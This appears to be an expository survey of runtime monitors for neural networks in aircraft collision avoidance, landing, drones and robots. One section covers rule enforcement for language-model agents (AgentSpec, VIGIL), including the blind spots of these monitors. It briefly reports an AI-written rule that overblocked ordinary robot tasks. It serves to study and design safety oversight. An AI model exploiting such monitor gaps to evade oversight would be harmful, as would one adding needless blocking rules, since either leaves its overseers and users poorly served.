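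Random testing would easily have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions on average, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Their backward search also found collisions at much less extreme speeds. They could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, and only under restricted conditions, such as when the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more.

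The head-on rule is of little use to a supervisor, even in the situation it was written for. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. The rule would also never become active in most head-on encounters, because its region is only 300 feet deep and the aircraft close more than six times that distance between the system's once-a-second advisory updates.

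A supervisor's rule needs a margin, like the braking distance calculated for the car. At 980 feet per second, a strong turn takes about 4.4 seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet to the side, so the rule would have to apply from about 8,500 feet, plus an allowance for delays. Katz and colleagues wrote their rules to check the networks before release, and a narrow region helps there because the verifier finishes sooner.

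The supervisor must also be able to tell from the input whether the precondition holds. For ACAS Xu this takes a few comparisons, once engineers have widened the precondition's input region to allow for sensor error. Engineers can rarely write such a precondition for the pixels of a camera image.

Leino and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their image experiment by using the network's own top answer as the precondition. If that answer belongs to a group of related classes, such as trees, the top five answers must all belong to that group. One of the original classifiers broke this rule on about 98% of images, and the layer removed every violation. But the rule only makes the answers consistent and doesn't correct a wrong top answer, so a network that mistakes a bus for an oak would return five kinds of tree.

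### Rejecting an output or correcting it

A supervisor that rejects an output needs something to put in its place. Leino and colleagues argue that aborting the computation is unacceptable for an unmanned aircraft in the middle of an encounter, and that correction lets it continue without interruption. How much the correction is worth depends on how many options the rule leaves open:

| Situation | What the rule permits | What the correction amounts to |
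|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Any top advisory, if "clear of conflict" is not last | Top advisory stays the same |
| Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Only "strong right" | The rule supplies the answer |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | A choice between two mild advisories |
| Intruder directly ahead and closing | Any of the four turns | A choice that may be wrong |

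Correction makes most sense when the rule leaves only one answer or when all the permitted answers are acceptable. If the rule leaves the direction of a turn open, the supervisor still relies on the network to choose it, despite good evidence that the network is failing. Switching to another controller would be safer if one is available and fast enough. Correction can also hide the network's rule violations because the system keeps working, so the supervisor should record every correction. Even with correction, the supervisor needs a fallback, because the correction layer abstains when rules conflict.

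Engineers can also remove violations before release. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) searches for inputs that break a rule, retrains the network with a penalty for those inputs, and repeats until a verifier confirms that none remain. The repaired network needs no extra computation in flight. However, retraining can change its outputs for other inputs, the process may fail to produce a compliant network, and verifiers scale poorly to large networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) does without a network and compresses the original tables with a data structure for logical functions.

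### Rules for the actions of a language-model agent

The same kind of rule can govern a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or sending money. The output to be checked is then the next action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

| Part of the rule | Bank transfer | Household robot |
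|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The agent is about to pour a liquid |
| Condition | The recipient is not a family member | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
| Response | Ask the user | Stop |

AgentSpec intercepts the agent before it acts, and checks again after each result and at the end of the task. It can reject an action by stopping the agent, correct it by carrying out a predefined action instead, ask the user, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it plan again. Rejection often does less harm here than it would in an aircraft on a collision course, because an action such as a bank transfer can usually wait for the user.

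Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. The first was a set of 750 instructions to write and run risky code. The agent reached the point of running a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The paper reports a rate of over 90%, but this leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been told to include. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 to be harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

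In a simulated household, the rules stopped the agent from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions. Without them, it had carried out up to 79%, depending on the type of hazard. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios that had previously led to traffic violations or a stuck car, every run with the rules complied. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical task. The researchers based the code rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks, so these results show how well rules handle dangers that somebody has already listed.

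Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. They caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. In the household, 95.56% of their alarms were correct, but they caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another enforced the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. *AutoSpec* (2026) instead uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to combine predefined conditions into rules.

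A rule about a single action cannot detect a violation made up of several actions that each look harmless. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a driving system. The agent estimates the camera's motion, skips the required validation, and uses the estimate to mark moving objects. Each step is permitted, and the final output passes its format check. VIGIL catches the error because it checks each planned action against the whole history, using rules such as "validate a result before using it". A language model translates the written instructions into these rules, but a conventional solver decides whether to allow or block each action. The surrounding system can then halt, ask the user, or return to an earlier state and plan again.

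On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 15.8 points higher than the best competing method's. It monitors only the actions that the agent's tools report, so it cannot detect anything that happens inside an opaque script.

These rules also depend on conditions that are harder to decide than a distance in feet. Whether a recipient is a family member may be a matter of judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, the money can be sent before anyone notices. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists fallible conditions and irreversible effects among the features of agents that classical enforcement theory does not account for. As with the aircraft, an agent can also obey the rules and still be wrong. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes an agent that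 breaks no policy and uses every tool in the required order, but edits a program without ever establishing that it needed the change.

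## Checking that the network is used within its specified conditions

Most requirements on a network apply only under stated conditions. For example, a specification may require a runway detector to find the runway in clear daylight from up to three nautical miles away. In fog the requirement does not apply, and pre-release tests are poor evidence of how the network will perform. The conditions a component is designed for are called its operational design domain (ODD). A supervisor has to check these conditions as well as the network's outputs, because the safety argument does not cover operation outside them.

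Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such a check on a drone that represented an air taxi. A network looks for people on the landing pad so that the aircraft can abort its landing. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the network's ODD only covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The aircraft can therefore be within its own limits but outside the network's ODD. From higher up, people cover too few pixels, and speed can blur the image.

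The team flew over mannequins inside and outside the ODD and labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. It did much better within the ODD, where it found 87% of the mannequins and 96% of its detections were correct, but it still missed about one mannequin in eight.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates several ways a car can misread traffic signs. If engineers developed the car for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that its training data covered.

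Mathieu Dario and colleagues in France make a similar division in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and assign a kind of monitor to each problem:

| Monitor | What it compares | Relation to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Operating conditions with their written limits | Checks a written condition directly |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | The input with the training data | Stands in for a complete description of acceptable inputs |
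| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The network's internal values or outputs with those seen when it was right | Stands in for the requirement that the output be correct |

Only the ODD monitor follows directly from the specification. Engineers can specify "no fog", but they cannot list everything a camera image may contain, so they have the supervisor check whether an image resembles the training data. The supervisor also has no ground truth, so it can only look for signs that the network is failing.

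The term "model scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. The scope of a network *f* is the set of inputs it gets right:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here Ω(*x*) is the true answer for input *x*. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, so each needs its own monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently, for inputs that do not activate the internal features the network's output relies on.

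Many researchers also use "out-of-distribution detector" for monitors that read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an odd internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

### How the monitors work

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD monitor is a set of range checks on the aircraft's position and attitude:

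| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image. In flight, satellite positioning and inertial sensors would supply the values. The network helps determine the aircraft's position, so the check requires another, possibly coarser, source for that position. In the study, the values came with the synthetic images and had no sensor error.

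The out-of-distribution monitor computes four properties of each image, following a method that Torens and colleagues developed for the drone. Each lies between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average colour saturation, also divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, it is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8. An image split evenly between two shades has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 0.125.
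- Edges is the share of pixels at which an edge-detecting filter responds strongly.

The engineers compute these properties for all the training images, fit a smooth distribution to each property, and set limits that exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. At runtime, the monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits. Checking four properties raises the rate of false alarms. If each check independently rejected 2% of ordinary images, together they would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%.

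Torens and colleagues simulated a camera fault by putting three layers of adhesive tape over the drone's lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score of the taped images never exceeded 0.01, while untaped images from flights within the ODD never scored below 0.1. Any limit between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly. Other out-of-distribution monitors are neural networks, such as the autoencoder in one pedestrian emergency-braking system.

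The out-of-model-scope monitor uses the box method introduced in *Outside the Box* (2019). The engineers run the network on its training images and record the values in one of its last layers for every correct detection. They divide these records into groups and define a box around each group using the smallest and largest value in each position. At runtime, the monitor accepts a detection only if its values in that layer fall inside a box.

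Suppose the monitor checks two internal values, and three correct detections gave (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 1.3) and (0.5, 1.6). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 for the first value and from 1.1 to 1.6 for the second. The monitor accepts a new detection at (0.3, 1.5) and rejects one at (0.3, 2.4). If the engineers had also included an incorrect detection at (0.9, 2.5), the box would have stretched to cover it, and the monitor would have accepted both new detections.

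Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out such mistakes. One of their image classifiers got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Even so, fitting the boxes only to correctly classified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% across 54 test scenarios, with almost no increase in false alarms.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues connected their monitors in series. The ODD monitor checks position and attitude, then the out-of-distribution monitor checks the image. The network then processes the image, and the box monitor checks the result. A rejection at any stage discards the image.

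The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The team counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. A detection was correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. Three measures, each a share of all the test images, describe a monitor's effect:

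- Safety gain: the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard: the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost: the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The last column below is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were justified |
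|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. The monitors stopped about 215 of the network's 447 errors, but also discarded correct results for about 688 images.

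Residual hazard falls whenever a monitor rejects more images, whatever the reason. The three monitors rejected 41% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097, not much more than the gain of about 0.082 expected from rejecting the same share at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three, compared with 20.2% before monitoring. Only the box monitor was much better than chance at picking out errors.

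The ODD monitor did little better than chance because the network worked almost as well outside the landing limits as inside them, with errors on about 22% of the images outside and 20% of those inside. On the drone, leaving the ODD reduced the network's performance far more, but there the team had deliberately flown at 80 metres and tilted the camera by 45 degrees.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their measures also treat every image separately, so they do not show how often an aircraft would land badly.

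### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, the team damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. Some of the results were:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Images rejected by out-of-distribution monitor | Residual hazard with that monitor | Residual hazard with box monitor |
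|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, light | 0.319 | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| Gaussian noise, heavy | 0.816 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Fog, heavy | 0.293 | 94.7% | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 19.4% | 0.327 | 0.326 |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel. For images with this noise, the out-of-distribution monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting nearly every image, including those on which the network was right. With light noise, the network was right on 68% of the set. Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable because such corruption is rare. But a camera that develops a fault in flight may produce noisy images for the rest of the landing, and the aircraft would then need another way to find the runway.

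The same monitor rejected 19.4% of images with medium frosted blur, compared with 19.1% of the same images undamaged, even though the network's error rate nearly doubled with the blur. Its four properties evidently do not capture this kind of damage.

One monitor can cover for another. The written ODD requires clear daylight without fog, but the dataset has no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor enforced the fog rule indirectly, by checking the appearance of the image. An aircraft with a visibility sensor could enforce it directly.

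### The dispute over unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for wrong outputs, and that unfamiliar input is a poor proxy for them. One difficulty is deciding what counts as unfamiliar. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't determine at which step the images left the training distribution.

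Even with a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, detecting unfamiliar images would differ from detecting errors, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and misclassify a familiar one. To measure how much this matters, researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which collection each image came from, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. In the easiest group, the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, so its answers to them were always wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to cause errors.

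These figures probably overstate the detector's benefit, because they depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy is given 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from unknown classes. It makes 630 errors on the first set and 10,000 on the second, and the perfect detector catches 94% of the total. With 1,000 unfamiliar images, it would catch 1,000 errors out of 1,630, or 61%. A vehicle that spends most of its time in familiar surroundings would be closer to the second case.

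Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on what the monitors were meant to detect. They recommend judging every monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, whatever method it uses. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for tests that score familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

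Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones, but they give another reason to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers build the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, for a particular operating domain. Outside that domain the system may work well, but nobody has shown that it will. On this view, rejecting an input that the network would have handled correctly can still be the right decision.

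The runway experiment supports both sides. On ordinary images, the monitor that looked for signs of failure discarded far fewer correct results than the one that used simple image statistics. On noisy images, it missed most of the errors, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on, while the image-statistics monitor caught them all. Dario and colleagues judged both monitors by the network's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and still found checking the input useful.

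A different criticism is that many out-of-distribution detectors do not detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that use a classifier's confidence or internal features. A classifier learns only the features that distinguish its training classes. In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

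Confidence has similar problems, since a classifier can assign low confidence to a familiar image and high confidence to a foreign one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on a large image collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average. Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Checks on brightness or edges avoid it because they do not use the classifier, but they also have gaps, as the frosted blur showed.

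*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a network's intended use. Without one, engineers can measure such a detector's false alarms, but not the share of all unsuitable inputs it will catch. That share is easier to estimate for a check on a written condition. In the paper's example, half of all cases of unsuitable use occur because the car has left Germany, and a location check detects this 99% of the time, so it catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all cases.

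### Where the limits come from

That calculation requires knowing which conditions matter and where their limits lie. Experts can sometimes set these limits directly. For a railway application, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts set limits on image brightness, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and let the part being photographed shift by up to 5 millimetres.

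Training data can easily fall outside the specified limits. When Dario and colleagues checked the runway dataset's 12,212 training images against the landing limits, only 7,868 (64%) were within them. They removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the out-of-distribution monitor would have learned to accept many images that the specification excludes. The share within the full ODD is at most 64%, because the team checked only position and attitude. Checking that an input resembles the training data therefore cannot replace checking it against the written conditions unless someone has first compared the training data with those conditions.

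Separate ranges also leave out how conditions interact. A safe landing speed depends on the weather, for example, and such relations are hard to write down in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions instead. Each recorded point *i* gives nearby conditions *x* an affinity α*ᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them as

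α(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*))

and counts *x* as inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If two recorded points give a new condition affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the others give none, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Where engineers have recorded conditions that are definitely outside, the method shrinks the influence of nearby points until those conditions fall below the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues chose a fixed formula over a neural network because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain (ODD). However, the result depends on whether someone has sorted the records correctly. Without that step, the method would have included the 36% of images in the runway dataset that the written limits exclude.

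Neither approach helps much when engineers buy a network without its training data and do not know its weaknesses. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, had this problem with a version of TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. They worked out its safe conditions from what happened to the aircraft:

1. They ran 500 simulations with different times of day, weather and starting positions.
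2. They checked each run against a requirement for the whole aircraft: come within 2.5 metres of the centre line within 10 seconds, and stay there.
3. They labelled each moment according to whether the aircraft would mostly meet the requirement over ten time steps, starting five steps later. The gap gives the supervisor time to act.
4. They trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the conditions, to predict the label. They weighted the training so that it would sooner raise a false alarm than miss a danger.

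The resulting monitor raised most of its alarms between noon and six in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Under heavy cloud, there was no shadow and the alarms largely stopped. Engineers could read this rule from the tree and add it to the specification.

In many simulations, the aircraft still left the runway near its 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centre line. The monitor could not have learned to account for the skid marks because they were not among its inputs. Once the team added them, it learned to hand over to a safe controller after ten time steps on a skid-marked stretch and to return control to the network afterwards. The team shows the improvement in example runs but gives no rates for missed dangers or false alarms.

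*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) extends the approach to a driving system and refines the monitor using cases it gets wrong. A learned monitor can still use only conditions that its designers thought to include and that the vehicle can observe. An aircraft can get the time of day from a clock, but it would need a second program to find skid marks in an image.

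## Checking requirements about what an image shows

Consider a rule for a robot arm that sorts parts: if the gripper holds an object, it does not drop the object before reaching the deposit box. In the past-time logic used for the motor rule, one version is

H( (Y *holds* ∧ ¬*holds*) → *at box* )

An example requirement is that, at every step so far, if the gripper held the object one step ago and no longer holds it, the object is at the box. The logic is simple, but *holds* and *at box* are not sensor readings like a current or a wind speed. If the robot has only a camera, the supervisor needs a program, in practice another neural network, to judge from the image whether each is true.

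### Predicting risk from degraded images

An earlier approach estimates how far the supervised network can be trusted under the present conditions, without judging what the image shows. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, demonstrate it on a network that reads seven German speed-limit signs and is right on 98% of clean test images. The York-led team built the monitor as follows:

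1. They chose two influences that could harm the network, haze and blur. To simulate haze, they blended every pixel with a haze colour: new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.
2. They applied five strengths of haze and five of blur, in every combination, to 4,110 images. This gave 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in total.
3. They ran the sign reader on each dataset and labelled the whole dataset by the result. Accuracy of at least 70% meant normal operation (15 datasets), 40 to 70% meant a reduced top speed (7), and less than 40% meant that the car should stop driving itself (3).
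4. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.

The second network labelled 92% of the test images correctly, though always answering "normal operation" would have scored 60%. The test was also easy, because the team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets. Copies of the same photograph, degraded by different amounts, could therefore appear in both sets, and the test contained no new kind of damage. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real haze is rarely uniform and that different accuracy thresholds would change the balance between missed risks and false warnings.

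The label describes a whole dataset rather than a single image, and in a dataset that barely qualifies as normal, the sign reader misreads three signs in ten. This kind of monitor can make a car slow down in haze, but it cannot check a rule about a gripper.

### Measuring the distance to a reference image

One way to evaluate the gripper rule is to train a separate detector for each term, but each detector adds its own errors, and each new term needs a new detector. Rules about individual neuron values are no better. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that they are opaque and reveal little about the system's safety.

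Embedding temporal logic uses a network's internal representation as a whole. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and a well-trained encoder gives similar scenes similar embeddings. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, first proposed the logic and used it to steer robots. In May 2026, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, turned it into a monitor. To set up a term such as *holds*, which logicians call a predicate, an engineer

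1. supplies one or more reference images that show the gripper holding an object,
2. runs them through the encoder to get the target embeddings,
3. chooses a distance function *d* that suits the way the encoder was trained, and
4. sets a threshold ε.

At runtime the monitor encodes the current camera image as *z* and computes its distance to the nearest target:

δ(*z*) = min *d*(*z*, *target*)

The predicate is true if δ(*z*) ≤ ε. Temporal operators then combine its truth values as in any other rule. The robustness, the margin by which the predicate holds, is ε − δ(*z*).

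In one of the paper's examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped. The threshold is 0.409. In four successive frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The last frame breaks the rule, and it does show the gripper closed on the object.

The engineer doesn't have to define "grasped" in terms of pixels, but the definition now depends on the encoder. If an image lies 0.427 from the target, nobody can tell whether the gripper, the lighting or the background accounts for that distance. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a limitation.

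### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The simplest way to choose ε is to label some recorded frames and pick the value with the best F1 score. This method gives no guarantee for new recordings, but conformal calibration does, and it needs only labelled cases that were not used for training.

Suppose the engineers have nine recorded demonstrations in which the robot picks up an object. In each one they look only at the frames in which the gripper really holds the object, and note the greatest distance to the reference images. This is the hardest frame to recognise, and a threshold below it would miss at least that frame. Sorted, the nine constructed scores are

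0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.58

The engineers accept a failure rate α of 20%. With *n* demonstrations, they take the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8

and the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is therefore 0.41. If a tenth demonstration comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 2 in 10. So, with a probability of at least 80%, the monitor recognises every frame of the new demonstration in which the gripper holds the object.

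The argument does not establish how good the encoder is. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the guarantee remains valid even when the score is useless, but the results become useless too. With a poor encoder, the threshold would be so high that *holds* would be true of almost any image.

A stricter guarantee requires more demonstrations. For a failure rate of 5%, the engineers would need the tenth-smallest score, which does not exist with only nine demonstrations, so they would need at least 19. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, they would need 999.

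The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of nine produces a worse threshold. By the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, the threshold has about a 5% chance of working for fewer than 57% of future demonstrations. They recommend around 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically puts the true rate between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

The guarantee covers how often the monitor is right over many cases like the calibration data, so its judgement on the current image may still be wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second is still right 90% of the time. Similarly, if one object in ten is made of glass, the monitor could fail on every glass object and still meet a 90% guarantee. A guarantee for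 every individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

### When the new cases are different

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case could swap places with any of the calibration cases without changing the statistics. Moving the robot to another factory violates this assumption. A robot that drops things may also violate it if all nine calibration demonstrations were successes.

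The failure can be severe. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models that predict kidney disease had a conformal guarantee of 90%, but on patients from a different dataset the predicted set contained the true answer only 22 to 25% of the time. In robotics, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure monitor on successful runs of known tasks and notes that the assumption holds only approximately for new tasks. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies a more robust version to runtime monitoring. This version widens the threshold to allow for a limited shift, but engineers have to know how large the shift can be.

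The guarantee also covers only one direction of error. A generous threshold for *holds* helps the monitor detect that the gripper has picked something up, but delays it in detecting that the object has gone, which hides a drop under the gripper rule. The engineers could add a separate predicate, *empty*, with its own reference images and calibrated threshold, and look for a change from *holds* to *empty*. If each predicate may fail in 10% of demonstrations, at least one may fail in up to 20%. They would also need a strict threshold for *at box*, because a drop counts as allowed if the monitor wrongly detects the object at the box.

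### What the experiments found

Kapoor and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated car and simulated robot arms, so the simulator supplied the ground truth. The table gives precision and recall, counted over frames.

| Predicate | Precision, best-F1 threshold | Recall, best-F1 threshold | Precision, conformal threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car has reached the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
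| Car is near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Arm has grasped the object | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Arm has placed the object | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The conformal threshold raised recall only for the first predicate, although the paper presents it as the cautious choice. For the other three, the best-F1 threshold was more permissive. The conformal threshold's advantage is that its failure rate is stated in advance.

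The monitor's average F1 score across three simulated manipulation tasks was 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two methods that detect unusual embeddings. The scores ranged from 0.961 on a pick-and-place task to 0.593 on sorting coloured blocks.

The results on recordings of real robots were mixed. Across five multi-phase episodes, the monitor had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, scored only 0.390 on the same episodes, but it was a small model from 2024.

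The test closest to the gripper rule used 15 other episodes. *Holds* had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.750. The predicate for having released the object had a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.162, and it was correct in 16.3% of frames. These figures imply that the monitor reported a release in nearly every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just released it. They also report that the monitor confirmed the sequence "hold, then release" in every episode, but they had selected the episodes because each contained that sequence, so a monitor that always reported the sequence would have done as well.

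Larger vision-language models also have trouble judging physical contact, which is necessary for checking whether a gripper holds an object. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether a robot had completed its task in 2,197 recorded attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had made contact, none exceeded 0.60, and in doubtful cases they tended to report success.

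### One representation for many rules

Retraining a monitor whenever the requirements change would be slow. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate a fixed set of values from images. A fixed calculation then uses these values to evaluate each rule, with no further learning. These values, unlike distances between embeddings, have a physical meaning, such as the clearance in front of a robot.

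In the main experiment, a robot crosses a junction with three pedestrians, and the monitor receives small overhead images. The monitor tracks seven quantities, and rules can refer to values from up to 16 time steps earlier. It can evaluate any rule over that period by storing all seven quantities for the present step and the previous 16, which takes 7 × 17 = 119 values.

Fewer values are enough if the engineers decide in advance which building blocks the rules may use. Here the blocks are "always" and "at least once", applied to each of the seven quantities over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. That makes 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 values, one robustness score per block. The monitor evaluates a rule by taking the smaller score for every "and" and the larger for every "or".

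Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information can support all these rules. Each block is a rule that the monitor has to evaluate, so any sufficient representation must allow the 70 scores to be recovered. The proof restricts the calculation to functions in which raising a score never lowers the result, and an error in the scores never causes a larger error in the result. Taking minimums and maximums satisfies both conditions. However, a rule about the last six steps is outside the family and would need a new network.

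Under the same two conditions, calibrating the scores also calibrates the rules. The engineers measure how far the network overestimates each score on calibration episodes, derive a margin from those errors, and subtract it from every new estimate. In a constructed example, a rule requires clearance in front and on the left, and the estimated scores are 1.4 and 0.9. With a margin of 0.5, the lower bounds are 0.9 and 0.4, and the monitor certifies the situation as safe based on the smaller one. With a margin of 1.0, the smaller bound is −0.1, and the monitor reports uncertainty.

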